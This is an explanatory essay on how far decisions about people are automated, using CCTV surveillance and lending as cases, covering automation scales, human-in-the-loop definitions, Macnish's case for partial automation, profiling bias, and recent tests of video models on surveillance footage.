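# Choosing the level of automation in algorithmic decisions, with CCTV surveillance as a case

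## Levels of automation in a decision

A decision's level of automation is how its steps are divided between a person and a machine. Banks, insurers, police forces and airports all use software to help judge people, and each must decide how much of the judging the software does. In one lending office, an employee reads every application and the computer only stores the form. In another, the computer reads the application, refuses it and sends the letter, with no employee involved. Most working systems fall between these two. Nearly all have a human somewhere in the process, so describing a system that way reveals little about its level of automation.

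The vocabulary for these arrangements comes from human factors engineering, the study of how people work with machines. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. This work produced a ten-level scale that engineers later applied to aviation, industry and car design. Closed-circuit television (CCTV) is a good case for applying the vocabulary to judgements about people, because the same cameras and control room can run at almost any level. An operator may watch the screens unaided, or software may draw her attention to some of them or raise the alarm by itself.

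### The four steps of a decision

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action.

Dealing with a suitcase left in a railway station involves four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing a response and carrying it out. Cameras first record the concourse. Software then detects that the suitcase has stayed put while its owner has moved away, and must work out whether a woman standing beside it is his companion. In *Unblinking Eyes*, a paper on the ethics of automating surveillance, Macnish (2012) describes a program by Sochman and Hogg that attempts this. The program infers who belongs together by modelling how people in a crowd move towards their goals,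 stay close to their own group and keep away from strangers, so that a bag left with a friend raises no alert. The possible responses are to ignore the bag, zoom in, send a guard or clear the hall. In the final stage, the guard walks over or an announcement instructs everybody to leave.

A woman applies online for a loan of £8,000. The lender's system collects her form, her credit history and her bank statements. A statistical model uses them to estimate the chance that she will not repay, say 6 per cent. The lender then chooses whether to approve the loan, refuse it, ask for a payslip or offer a smaller sum, and carries out that choice by making a bank transfer or sending a letter.

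Each example also has a filter, the step that selects which observed cases get further attention. In the station, the filter is the alert. In the loan office, it may be a rule that lets the computer settle the high and low scores and sends the middle range, called the referral band, to an employee. A filter can in effect decide a case, even though it may look like harmless preparation for the real decision. If the software passes over the suitcase and nobody happens to be watching that screen, the station takes no action.

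### False positives, false negatives and where they end

A false positive is a case that the system wrongly flags, and a false negative is a case that it misses. Macnish gives the example of an alarm at a shop door. A customer who has paid for everything but sets it off is a false positive, and a thief who leaves without setting it off is a false negative. In lending, the system flags bad risks, so a false positive is an applicant it flags who would have repaid, and a false negative is a borrower it does not flag who then defaults.

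Whether a result is a false positive or a false negative depends on what the system is meant to detect. Macnish imagines a terrorist who passes through an airport on the way to visit his mother. If the target is any terrorist, a system that lets him through has produced a false negative. If the target is a person about to destroy an aircraft, letting him through was correct, and stopping him would be a false positive, though a welcome one.

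Systems often filter in stages, so a person wrongly flagged at an early stage may be cleared at a later one. In Macnish's airport example, CCTV operators look for suspicious individuals, then look longer at the ones they have picked. Staff on the ground observe whoever remains, take some of them aside for interview, and finally arrest or release them. The first stage might produce 1,000 false positives and the second 500. Most of these people never learn that anyone was watching them, although they may have lost some privacy. A false positive, or wrongly flagged case, is final if no later step of the system removes it and the person bears the consequence. Otherwise it is non-final. Suppose software wrongly marks an applicant for refusal. If an employee then approves her, the false positive is non-final. If the refusal letter goes out and she never uses her right to complain, it is final.

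The number of false positives in a real programme can depend heavily on the definitions used. Under SPOT (Screening Passengers by Observation Techniques), officers of the US Transportation Security Administration looked for signs of stress, fear or deception in airport passengers. People rather than machines made the selection, but the terms apply equally well. According to the counts that Macnish takes from a government audit, officers observed an estimated 2 billion people between May 2004 and August 2008, gave 151,943 of them a secondary screening, interviewed 14,104 and arrested 1,083. If every arrest counts as a success, the 13,021 people who were interviewed but not arrested were final false positives. However, none of the arrests was for a terrorist offence, so if the target was terrorists, all 14,104 were final false positives. The other 137,839 people received only the secondary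 screening, and they count as non-final false positives if the serious burden is taken to begin with the interview.

### Manual, partial and full automation

Macnish sorts surveillance systems by who filters the cases, selecting those that need attention, and who decides them. In manual operation, a person does both. In full automation, the machine does both, and a person at most audits the results afterwards or hears an appeal. In partial automation, the machine filters and a person decides before anyone acts. Macnish distinguishes partial automation by the involvement of a person at some point while the process is still running. In a fourth combination, people filter and a machine decides. Macnish mentions this for cases where the equipment is so expensive that it is cheaper to have staff do the first selection, but sets it aside as uncommon.

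This scheme suits CCTV, where almost nothing the cameras record needs a response. In lending, however, every applicant must get an answer, so a lender may have no filter in Macnish's sense and instead have an employee read every file with a score printed at the top. Partial automation, also called "hybrid", therefore has to cover any arrangement in which the machine selects, scores or recommends and a person decides before the action follows. The reviewer is the person who accepts or rejects the machine's output before it takes effect, which in a CCTV control room is the operator.

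Partial automation comes in two forms, which differ in what the reviewer can see. Macnish's unblinkered operator gets the machine's alerts but can still watch every camera. His blinkered operator sees only the scenes that the machine has flagged. In lending, the equivalent of the blinkered operator is an employee who receives only the applications in the referral band.

A blinkered reviewer sees all of the machine's alerts and nothing else, so she can remove its false positives but cannot find its false negatives. An unblinkered reviewer can find both, provided she has any attention left after dealing with the alerts. She can also follow whomever she likes, for good reasons or bad ones. Macnish argues that one of these two forms of partial automation is usually preferable to either extreme.

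### The ten-level scale

The scale named after Sheridan and Verplank divides automation more finely than the three modes do. It runs from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the person. The middle column below paraphrases the version that Parasuraman and colleagues published in 2000, and the right-hand column applies it to a refused loan.

| Level | What the computer does | In the loan office |
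|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | An employee reads the file, decides and writes the letter |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The screen lists every possible answer to the applicant |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows a smaller loan and a refusal |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen shows "refuse" |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The letter goes out when the employee clicks |
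| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The letter goes out at five o'clock unless the employee stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The employee gets a notice of each refusal |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The employee can look the refusal up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it so decides | The employee hears of the refusal only if the software reports it |
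| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The lender's staff have no part in the refusal |

The middle column covers three different subjects. Levels 2 to 4 concern how many options the person sees. Levels 5 and 6 concern whose action or inaction puts the decision into effect. From level 7 on, the levels differ only in what the person learns afterwards. The list does not cover who gathered or analysed the information. An operator who can see the whole station and one who cannot are therefore both at level 5 if they must approve an alert before a guard sets off.

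### A level for each step

Parasuraman and colleagues dealt with that gap by giving each of the four functions its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic, so that a system is described by four levels. In the station, gathering and analysis might be almost fully automatic, the choice of response mostly human, and the action entirely human, since a guard has to walk across the concourse. The online lender may automate all four functions, or all except the choice. In the second case, an employee makes the decision, but the system collects the data and computes the score she bases it on.

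The model is also meant as a basis for choosing the levels. Its primary criteria concern what a given arrangement does to the performance of the person who works in it, and there are four of them:

- Mental workload. Alerts should spare the operator effort, but a system that sends her forty an hour, each needing a form, may leave her busier than before.
- Situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is going on around her. An operator who has not looked at the concourse for an hour will struggle to interpret a sudden clip from it.
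- Complacency, or checking too little because the machine is usually right.
- Skill degradation. An employee who has not assessed an application from scratch for three years may no longer be able to.

The secondary criteria come only after the primary ones. They include how reliable the automation is, how much harm its wrong decisions and actions cause, and how easily it integrates with surrounding systems.

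The human criteria come first because, in the view of Parasuraman and colleagues, automation changes what the remaining person does and can add new coordination work. A lender would probably start instead with the accuracy of its scoring model. But Mica Endsley argues in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) that as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, its operators understand less of what is happening and become less likely to manage a takeover when one is necessary. If she is right, an organisation cannot perfect the machine first and then rely on a reviewer to catch its errors, because improving the machine makes the reviewer less able to step in. In an earlier experiment on a dynamic control task, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber explored a possible remedy, which was to use intermediate levels of automation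 to keep operators involved instead of giving each task wholly to the person or the machine.

The model was developed around people who operate equipment. It covers the people affected by a decision, such as an applicant or a passer-by, mainly through the consequences of errors. Anyone using the model would have to add the questions of whether those people can get an explanation and whether the filter disproportionately flags teenagers.

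### In the loop and on the loop

Writers on AI policy seldom use the ten levels. They speak loosely of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes to define both phrases by cause and effect. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without her contribution. Her role, which the paper calls a gate, is constitutive because her act is part of what makes the decision. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default and she can prevent, change or override them. This role is corrective, and the paper calls it a switch.

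At level 5 of the ten-level scale, the computer acts only if the operator approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the operator objects in time. This is one of nine steps on the scale, but it is a change in kind because it changes what happens when the operator does nothing. If the operator faints, at level 5 the guard is not sent and the alerts accumulate, whereas at level 6 the system still uses the loudspeakers to clear the hall.

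The distinction also settles how to classify a veto window, which the three modes leave open. A veto window involves a person while the process is running, so by Macnish's criterion it is partial automation. Yet a person who lets the window close has not decided anything. Baum and Laux accept that someone on the loop becomes necessary for an outcome, but only when she steps in and changes that outcome. A lender's process with a veto window is therefore best described as fully automated for every application that goes through without intervention, and partly automated for the few that an employee stops.

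Corrective involvement can come at different times. An operator with a cancel button acts before the decision takes effect. A manager who reads the log every Friday cannot undo Monday's evacuation but can adjust the software to prevent a repeat. Someone who sets the bag detector's sensitivity before the station opens shapes all of the day's alerts without looking at any. Baum and Laux call these three modes synchronous, asynchronous and anticipatory, respectively. Full automation in the sense used above rules out only synchronous involvement.

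Baum and Laux argue that a gate, where a person must approve each decision, does not necessarily protect people better than a switch, where a person can step in. An employee who must click "approve" on every refusal, and does so without thinking, protects nobody. A supervisor with the training, information and authority to step in may protect applicants much better, even though most refusals go out without her involvement. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for someone with that preparation. They are wary of giving the job to the employee who does the clicking, because she would be checking a process she is part of.

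They also draw a distinction about judgement, which is independent of the causal one. In some arrangements, the person could have reached the same view on her own. Their example is a radiologist who looks at the mammogram herself after software has marked the suspicious areas. In others, the content of her view depends on the machine, as when a surgeon sees the boundaries of a tissue only through a computer-generated overlay. An employee who has the applicant's bank statements is in the radiologist's position. If she has only the score and a few reason codes, she has nothing to check the machine's output against, whatever her causal role.

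### Objections to scales

Human factors researchers have criticized the levels for decades. One objection, from Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues in their work on human–robot teams, is that a scale divides a job into separate tasks for the person or the machine, while in joint work those tasks depend on each other. An operator can judge an alert about a suitcase only if the display shows her what triggered it. The software would waste less of her time if it had a record of which bags she had already checked. Two control rooms could both run at level 5 and differ in these respects, because the level does not specify what the display shows or what the software records.

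Experience in aviation and oil drilling gives the objection some support. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US aviation report on airlines that first defined explicit levels of cockpit automation for their pilots. Several of the airlines later dropped the levels. Pilots can switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features on and off separately, and the combinations do not form a single scale from low to high automation. Jamieson also recalls a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling where nobody said yes when a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful.

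Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, makes a different objection, that a one-dimensional scale falsely implies that each gain in automation is a loss of human control. He puts automation and human control on separate axes. An airbag is high on automation and low on control, because there is no time for a person to intervene, while playing the piano is low on automation and high on control. A surgical robot that lets a surgeon make finer incisions is high on both, which is where he thinks designers should usually aim. In a control room, software that follows one person from camera to camera at the operator's request would also count as high on both, whereas software that sends the guard by itself reduces the operator's control. The two objections rest on different views of computers, since Shneiderman rejects the idea, which he attributes to Johnson and colleagues,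 that computers are teammates.

Shneiderman's second axis, which measures the user's control, needs care when the decision is about a person. Giving a CCTV operator more control also gives her more freedom to watch whomever she dislikes. He does count excessive human control among the dangers, but most of his examples are mistakes with machinery, such as a drunk driver starting a car.

Defenders of levels of automation argue that they are useful despite their flaws. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber grants that experiments on levels have given inconsistent results, but holds that levels are still handy, that designers have nothing better, and that researchers should refine them rather than discard them. He points to the car industry, which has adopted its own levels. Wickens (2017), one of the three who proposed the four-function model, responds in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20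 Years After* to Kaber's doubts about the model's usefulness in design. He simplifies the model in some respects and elaborates it in others, and claims to meet some of those doubts. Endsley keeps levels of automation as one design choice among others, such as automation that adapts to circumstances.

Jamieson and Skraaning are not persuaded that levels of automation predict performance. The main evidence that they do is a 2014 review by Onnasch and colleagues of 18 experiments, only four of which used participants who were not students. Jamieson and Skraaning tabulate the results of those four with those of their own experiment on licensed nuclear plant operators. Of the 15 correlations between the degree of automation and some measure of performance, workload or situation awareness, 12 are zero. On routine performance of the main task, one study has a strong negative correlation and another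 a perfect positive one. Five studies are few, and a zero here means only that no statistically significant difference was found, but this is still poor support for choosing a level from a chart. Jamieson and Skraaning concede that the predictions may hold for simple work that students learn in a few hours. This could matter for decisions about people, since accepting or rejecting a score on a screen may be closer to a student's laboratory task than to running a reactor.

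Thomas Sheridan never claimed as much for the scale as some of its users have. Shneiderman quotes him as surprised in 2000 at how seriously people had taken the levels, and Canellas and Haga (2020) quote him as saying in 2018 that they were never meant to be "a prescription for designing automation". A level assigned to each step can still accurately describe who does what, even if it predicts nothing about performance. The description also needs to state what each party can see and what happens if the person does nothing.

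### Hard cases

The speed camera looks like the simplest example of full automation. Macnish quotes the philosopher Emrys Westacott on machines that clock speeds, read number plates and issue tickets. Such a machine measures every car, selects those over the limit and decides, and the driver deals with a person only on appeal. But if an employee must check the plate in each photograph before the ticket goes out, that check is a gate and the system is partly automated. People also set the speed limit and the margin above it that triggers the camera. On Baum and Laux's account, officials who can revise that margin as results come in are on the loop in the anticipatory sense, though they don't decide any driver's case.

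In another case, a lender's employees receive a score, have full authority to depart from it, and never do. Formally, the score is advice, so the system is at level 4. The employees may have checked the score and agreed each time, their manager may discourage exceptions, or they may show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. Baum and Laux's definition does not distinguish these possibilities. Under that definition, employees are in the loop if no decision would be made without them, even if they have never changed an outcome. Applicants get the same results from this lender as from a fully automated one. Whether a person is in the loop also depends on which process is assessed. The lender's process includes a person, but the process of the agency that computes the score may not. The EU's highest court has held, in a case about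 the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision.

A lender could let software approve loan applications but leave every refusal to an employee. This system has no single level of automation, because it is fully automated for the applicants the software approves and partly automated for the rest. If the software marks a good applicant as risky, the employee reviews the application, so the false positive may not be final. If the software approves a bad risk, the false negative is final as soon as the transfer clears. This arrangement suits a lender that worries more about wrongly refusing people than about lending to some who will default. However, the employee sees only applications that the software has marked as risky, so she may come to expect that they deserve refusal. The phrase "automatic approval with human refusal" could also describe a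 different system, a veto window, in which an approval takes effect unless someone objects by the end of the day.

The last example is a reviewer who has three seconds for each case, or 1,200 cases an hour. Suppose she is a CCTV operator, the clips last ten seconds, and no guard responds until she presses a key. This arrangement meets the definition of partial automation, she is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, and an organisation chart would show a human decision on every alert. But she only has time to read the label that the software attached, not to watch the clip. Her keystroke passes on the software's judgement without adding her own, so in practice the decision is fully automated, with a three-second delay.

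An organisation can test which level of automation it is actually using. It can remove the human reviewer for an hour to see whether decisions wait for her approval or go ahead unless she intervenes. It can then add cases to her queue where it knows the machine's output is wrong, and count how many she catches. Her rate of agreement with the machine can't replace this second test, because even a careful reviewer will nearly always agree with a machine that is nearly always right.

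## The argument for partly automated CCTV

Macnish's case for partial automation, in *Unblinking Eyes*, rests mainly on effectiveness. It runs in four steps:

1. Surveillance that cannot achieve its purpose is unjustified, because it still harms the people it watches.
2. Operators have more screens than they can follow, so they choose whom to watch, and often choose by stereotype.
3. A machine never tires, but it misreads behaviour and applies any bias in its code to everyone.
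4. A machine filter followed by a human decision is therefore the most effective arrangement.

He then chooses between the blinkered and the unblinkered operator based on privacy and the distance between the operator and the people on screen. He cites research on operators and pedestrians, but he does not measure how well manual, partly automated or fully automated CCTV performs.

### Effectiveness and purpose

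Macnish borrows the demand for effectiveness from just war theory, which holds that a war with no chance of success is unjust even if its cause is good. Cameras in a shopping street intrude on the privacy of everyone who walks down it. Catching or preventing thefts might justify that intrusion, but if the cameras do neither, nothing justifies it. He also claims that if two systems both have some downside, the less effective one is less ethical, other things being equal.

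Other things are seldom equal. A better filter might only catch more dog owners who fail to clean up after their pets, which Macnish himself mentions as surveillance that may not be warranted. It is also unclear how many camera systems are effective enough to pass his test. *The Future of Video Analytics for Surveillance and Its Ethical Implications*, a survey by Adams and Ferryman from around 2012, cites a review by Welsh and Farrington of 22 rigorous studies of CCTV, which found a statistically significant fall in crime only in car parks. If street cameras achieve little whoever watches them, Macnish's premise is a reason to take them down, unless a better filter would make them more effective.

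Nobody can judge whether a system is effective without knowing its purpose, as the US airport programme SPOT shows. Its 14,104 interviews led to 1,083 arrests, about one for every 13 interviews, but none was for a terrorist offence. Government auditors believed that at least 16 people allegedly involved in terrorist plots had passed through eight SPOT airports on at least 23 occasions, and officers stopped none of them. Politicians and journalists called the programme a failure.

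Macnish thinks this criticism was too quick, since a terrorist with no attack planned for that day has no particular reason to look nervous. The programme's stated aims covered terrorists and also other criminals who posed a risk, without making clear whether any terrorist counted or only one about to attack. Its errors differ with each reading:

| Target | Correct arrests | Final false positives | Known false negatives |
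|---|---|---|---|
| Any terrorist | 0 | 14,104 | At least 16 people |
| A terrorist about to destroy an aircraft | 0 | 14,104 | None known |
| Any terrorist or other criminal | 1,083 | 13,021 | At least 16 people, plus an unknown number of criminals |

The last row makes the programme look more successful than it was. Of the people arrested, 39 per cent were in the country illegally and 16 per cent had fraudulent or suspect documents, and Macnish doubts that they were much of a threat to airports. A council that wants to compare its operators with software faces the same difficulty, because it has to decide whether the cameras are there to detect fights, thefts or lost children before it can count the mistakes of either.

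### Overloaded operators

In 2007, Glasgow had eight CCTV operators for 420 monitors, or about 50 each. In 2011, Corby had two operators for up to 67 cameras, and Worcester had one employee for up to 100 monitors. Macnish gives several reasons why operators miss things. One is inattentional blindness, in which an observer concentrates on one detail and misses something odd elsewhere in the scene. Another is change blindness, the failure to notice a large change that happens during a blink or while a camera pans. Nothing happens for most of a shift, so operators get bored, which makes both kinds of blindness worse.

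Operators who cannot watch everything have to choose what to watch. Macnish's evidence on how they choose comes from *The Maximum Surveillance Society* (1999), by Clive Norris and Gary Armstrong, who observed 25 operators in three British control rooms for 592 hours between May 1995 and April 1996. They recorded 888 targeted surveillances, in which an operator singled out a person or event to watch. Teenagers made up less than 15 per cent of the UK population but 39 per cent of the people targeted, and 65 per cent of those targeted for no obvious reason. Operators also disproportionately targeted men and black people, and some used racist language.

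The targeted surveillances led to 45 police deployments and to arrests in 12 incidents, or about one such incident for every 74 surveillances. (Norris and Armstrong give the arrests as 24 per cent of deployments, but 12 out of 45 is 27 per cent.) Teenagers accounted for 23 per cent of the deployments and 18 per cent of the arrests, well below their share of the operators' attention. The comparison is suggestive, but 18 per cent of so few arrests may be only two or three people. Macnish concedes that the areas may have had unusually many teenagers and that police often let teenagers off with a warning, though he doubts that this explains the whole gap.

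He has wider doubts about the study. It was 15 years old when he wrote, and the British government had since helped pay for more than a thousand new CCTV schemes. It covered only three of hundreds of control rooms, all run by local authorities, although most of the country's cameras were privately owned. Norris and Armstrong themselves traced many of the problems to the operators' relationship with the local police. Operators may or may not have become more professional since the study.

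These doubts weaken his own argument. The study is his main evidence that operators filter by stereotype, so if it is too old to show that today's operators are prejudiced, it can't show that they need a machine to correct them either. The claim that operators are overloaded is better supported, since it depends only on the number of screens per person and some well-known limits of attention.

### The shoplifting cities

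Macnish invents four cities to show what is wrong with filtering by group. Each has 10,000 residents, 2,000 of them teenagers. He assumes that surveillance always catches the shoplifters it targets, and asks what happens if operators watch only teenagers.

| City | Shoplifters | Of whom teenagers | Shoplifters missed | Innocent teenagers under suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleptopolis I | 5,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
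| Cleptopolis II | 2,001 | 2,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Diebesstadt I | 1,100 | 1,100 | 0 | 900 |
| Diebesstadt II | 1,999 | 1,999 | 0 | 1 |

In the two Cleptopolises every teenager steals, so watching teenagers wrongs none of them. Watching only teenagers works almost perfectly in Cleptopolis II but misses 60 per cent of the shoplifters in Cleptopolis I. In the two Diebesstadts only teenagers steal, so the operators miss nobody, but in Diebesstadt I they treat 900 innocent people as suspects because of their age. Even the single innocent teenager in Diebesstadt II has a complaint, and its weight depends on how much one values individual rights.

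In real cities, the two problems occur together. Macnish gives no figures for this case, but suppose that 200 of the 2,000 teenagers steal, along with 400 of the 8,000 other residents. Teenagers are then twice as likely as others to be shoplifters. Operators who watch only teenagers still miss 400 of the 600 shoplifters and put 1,800 innocent teenagers under suspicion. The year's arrests would consist of 200 teenagers and no one else, which would seem to confirm that the operators were right. Macnish calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy. He concludes that there should be a presumption against group profiling unless a significant majority of the group deserve to be watched, the benefits outweigh the harms, and the surveillance is effective and warranted in the particular case.

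Profiling can be an efficient use of an operator's limited attention. In Cleptopolis I, an operator who can follow only 2,000 people does best to follow the teenagers, since all of them steal, compared with 37.5 per cent of everyone else. Her policy is poor only in comparison with monitoring the whole city, which a tireless machine might be able to do. Profiling harms innocent teenagers in Diebesstadt I regardless of this comparison, so the argument from fairness is stronger here than the argument from effectiveness.

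Watching for suspicious behaviour instead of age may not avoid the problem. Macnish points out that "suspicious" is usually poorly defined and can be a cover for group profiling. Behaviour also differs between groups. Teenagers who stand outside a McDonald's with their hoods up may look threatening to an adult without meaning to.

### What the machine gets wrong

A program doesn't get bored or look away, but in 2012 it could recognise only what its code described. Macnish imagines software that raises an alarm when somebody bends down beside a car for a while, in case they are breaking in. The person may be tying a shoelace, stroking a dog or having a coughing fit. A human observer would see this at once, but a programmer would have to anticipate each possibility and write it into the code. Macnish thought that computers would probably lack this kind of common sense for the foreseeable future.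 He also expected the software to miss some real threats (false negatives), since no code can list every way of doing harm and people who intend harm adapt to avoid detection.

Machines might be fairer than people. Westacott's speed camera, unlike a traffic officer, is unaffected by a driver's race, sex or manner. Macnish replies that people write the code and choose the data, so software can be prejudiced too. If operators in Cleptopolis I mostly film teenagers, a programmer who models shoplifting on those recordings will actually model how teenagers behave. The software will catch 40 per cent of the shoplifters and appear successful, despite missing the other 3,000. A prejudiced program also affects more people than a prejudiced operator, who watches only her own screens.

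His real example is the bag detector by Sochman and Hogg, which infers who is together from how people walk. Walking habits vary between countries. Average walking speed is 65 metres a minute in Riyadh and 84 in Canada, and Germans and Indians tolerate different amounts of personal space in dense crowds. If the programmers set the model's values by watching middle-aged Western men, the software might correctly classify a Westerner's bag as left with a friend but report the same act by a non-Westerner as an abandoned bag.

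Macnish presents this as a possibility, without evidence that the detector did it. The detector was part of SUBITO, the EU project that funded his research. According to Adams and Ferryman, SUBITO's system gave the correct result in all but one of a series of staged scenes. In that one, it wrongly grouped two people together, the opposite of the error Macnish feared. But the scenes were staged outdoors, so they are weak evidence of how the system would treat travellers from many cultures in a crowded airport.

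Later research better supports his point about data. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in a huge collection of captioned web images that developers have used to train vision models. They found that the data disproportionately linked men, and people who looked Black or Middle Eastern, with crime-related content. The associations in the data also predicted 60 to 70 per cent of the gender bias in two models, CLIP and Stable Diffusion. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) tested several small models that answer questions about images and found that they tended to attribute negative traits to people with darker skin.

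Bias in the data does not always lead to unequal results. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) reports only small differences in accuracy between demographic groups when models had to name the action in a video, but this is weak reassurance because the models answered "standing" in roughly two-thirds or more of cases, whoever was on screen. Bias may matter most when there is little evidence to go on. When eleven language models classified written emergency calls in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026), the suspect's demographic group influenced them most in calls with no sign of a threat. If video models behave the same way, people who are doing nothing in particular are most at risk.

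Macnish argues that unintended bias is less insulting than contempt, and that a programmer can remove it from every control room at once, whereas a manager has to retrain operators one by one. But the programmer has to know where to look for the bias. Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, gave three models 928 videos from Amazon's Ring home cameras and asked whether somebody should call the police. Dark skin did not make a "yes" more likely. But after controlling for the activity, the time of day and other factors, two of the models, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0, answered "yes" less often for videos from neighbourhoods with more white residents, although the researchers had not given them the videos' locations. The researchers suspect that developers had concentrated on skin tone and not addressed other sources of bias.

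### Combining the two

In Macnish's account of partial automation, the machine does the constant watching and simple recognition that people do badly, and the operator judges what the people on screen intend. An operator with fewer scenes to consider has less need to rely on stereotypes when choosing among them. Macnish says this depends on the machine being able to do the initial filtering.

He also accepts more false positives from the software to avoid false negatives. Suppose that terrorists about to attack an aircraft almost always walked at 60 metres a minute, and that most other people walked faster. Software that flagged only that speed would miss a terrorist with a limp. Flagging everyone who walked at that speed or slower would catch him along with many harmless people, whom the operator could clear before any guard approached them. The extra errors do little harm as long as a later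 step removes them, but they would do far more if the operator's approval fired a remote-controlled gun.

Macnish thinks false alarms may even help. An operator who believes that the machine works well without her may stop checking it, but she is less likely to do so if she knows that 60 per cent of its alerts are wrong. Too many false alarms, however, can have the reverse effect. *PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites research on weather warnings and hospital alarms as evidence that people lose trust in alerts that are often wrong. Macnish gives no evidence that 60 per cent is low enough to avoid this loss of trust.

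More seriously, he never compares the arrangements on the same footage, counting what each one misses and whom it wrongly stops. His discussion of prejudice shows why the result of such a comparison is uncertain. An operator might notice that the software is biased and report it. She might share the bias, so nobody notices it. Or she might overrule the software when it is right, like an operator in Cleptopolis who dismisses an alert about a middle-aged thief because "only teenagers do that sort of thing".

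A further problem with the unblinkered form is that its operator has as many screens as before, and gets alerts as well. The alerts spare her only from looking for behaviour that the software can recognise. For everything else, she is still doing the manual job that Macnish criticised, with the same limits of attention and the same temptation to watch teenagers. Macnish has shown only that partial automation could be the best of the available arrangements.

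### Privacy, distance and discretion

Macnish illustrates the privacy problem with John, a CCTV operator, who sees his former girlfriend Jessica go into a shop that sells lingerie and sex toys. If he had been standing in the street, she could have seen him and come back another day. An automated camera would not single her out for being his former girlfriend. Under partial automation, a blinkered John sees her only if the software flags her. An unblinkered John can still follow her, and he may feel freer to do so if he trusts the software to catch anything important. Partial automation therefore protects privacy better when the operator is blinkered.

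This argument treats privacy as a matter of what the operator sees, but Adams and Ferryman draw attention to what the system can infer. One argument for tolerating ordinary CCTV was that following a person from camera to camera took immense labour. After the London bombings of July 2005, police seized 90,000 tapes and hard drives and had to search more than 6,000 hours of footage. Software that automatically tracks everyone removes this practical protection. Restricting the operator's view does not restore it, because the system could store a complete record of Jessica's afternoon even if John saw less of her.

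Designers can blur faces or replace them with artificial ones, but this makes the software less accurate. In *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video* (2025), Benschop, Meo and colleagues tested four small models on videos of fighting or normal behaviour. Blurring faces lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 5 percentage points and raised the false-positive rate by 2 to 10.5 points. Replacing whole bodies lowered accuracy by 4 to 11.3 points. A control room could avoid this loss by blurring only the operator's view, but the software would still receive everyone's unblurred face.

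Macnish also considers distance. An operator in a control room is in no danger, so she can think calmly and ask for advice. But she usually can't hear what people are saying, and she may hesitate when a police officer on the spot would have stepped in. She also never meets the people she watches, so nothing corrects her prejudices about them. More automation increases the distance and leaves less room for discretion, which an operator can use to be unfair or to be kind. In Macnish's example, a homeless man who has no way of getting a travel card can't explain his situation to a ticket gate on the London Underground. Similarly, a person might have to behave suspiciously to get a blinkered operator's attention.

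If these effects cancel out, the choice depends on privacy, and Macnish concludes that the blinkered form would generally be better in a perfect world. But he gives little reason to think that they do cancel out. Giving an operator less discretion protects the people she would have picked on but deprives others of help she would have given, and the benefit to the first group does not compensate the second.

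In 2012 he nevertheless preferred the unblinkered operator in most cases, because software recognised so few kinds of behaviour that a blinkered operator would have missed too much. He expected that in most cases the operator would see less and less as software improved. But he thought some systems might never need the narrower view. If equipment that detects traces of explosives on luggage gives only a few false alarms a day, for example, the operator can easily handle them and further filtering may be unnecessary. In either case, he insisted that a person should remain in the process, because removing her would place too much faith in computers.

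### What video models can now interpret

The systems of that period used explicit rules or a statistical model of normal movement in a scene. A typical rule classed a bag as abandoned once its owner had been more than a set distance away for more than a set time. According to Adams and Ferryman, such systems performed best in simple, controlled scenes and worse with crowds, clutter and changing light.

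Developers train vision-language models on very large numbers of images and texts. The models can then describe a clip or answer a question about it in ordinary language, without anyone having to write a rule about shoelaces. Macnish explains machines' lack of common sense by saying that they can recognise only what their code lists. That explanation no longer applies, but this does not establish how well the models judge what they see.

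On general video, the best models have come fairly close to people on some tasks. In *Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026), people chose the correct continuation of a video from four options 80 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 70 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The same model did much worse on a yes-or-no task called causal memory distortion, scoring 58 per cent, compared with 80 for people and 50 for guessing. *No Place to Hide* (2026), which tests whether models report things that are not in a video, found that the strongest models achieved a large fraction of the human score on several measures.

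Surveillance footage is harder, and the early results were poor. In the Ring study by Jain and colleagues, GPT-4 recommended calling the police for 12 per cent of the videos in which human annotators saw no crime, Gemini 1.0 for 39 per cent and Claude 3 Sonnet for 43 per cent. GPT-4's figure excludes the four-fifths of requests it refused to answer. In neighbourhoods where most residents were not white, Claude recommended calling the police equally often whether or not there was a crime. These models are now several generations old.

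Benschop and colleagues got better results on the narrower question of whether a video shows a fight. Their four models, small enough for an organisation to run on its own hardware, classified about 82 to 86 per cent of videos correctly and wrongly reported a fight in 8.5 to 24.5 per cent of normal videos. The researchers, one of whom works at the Dutch National Policelab AI, considered the models promising for simple tasks but not reliable enough for complex surveillance without human involvement.

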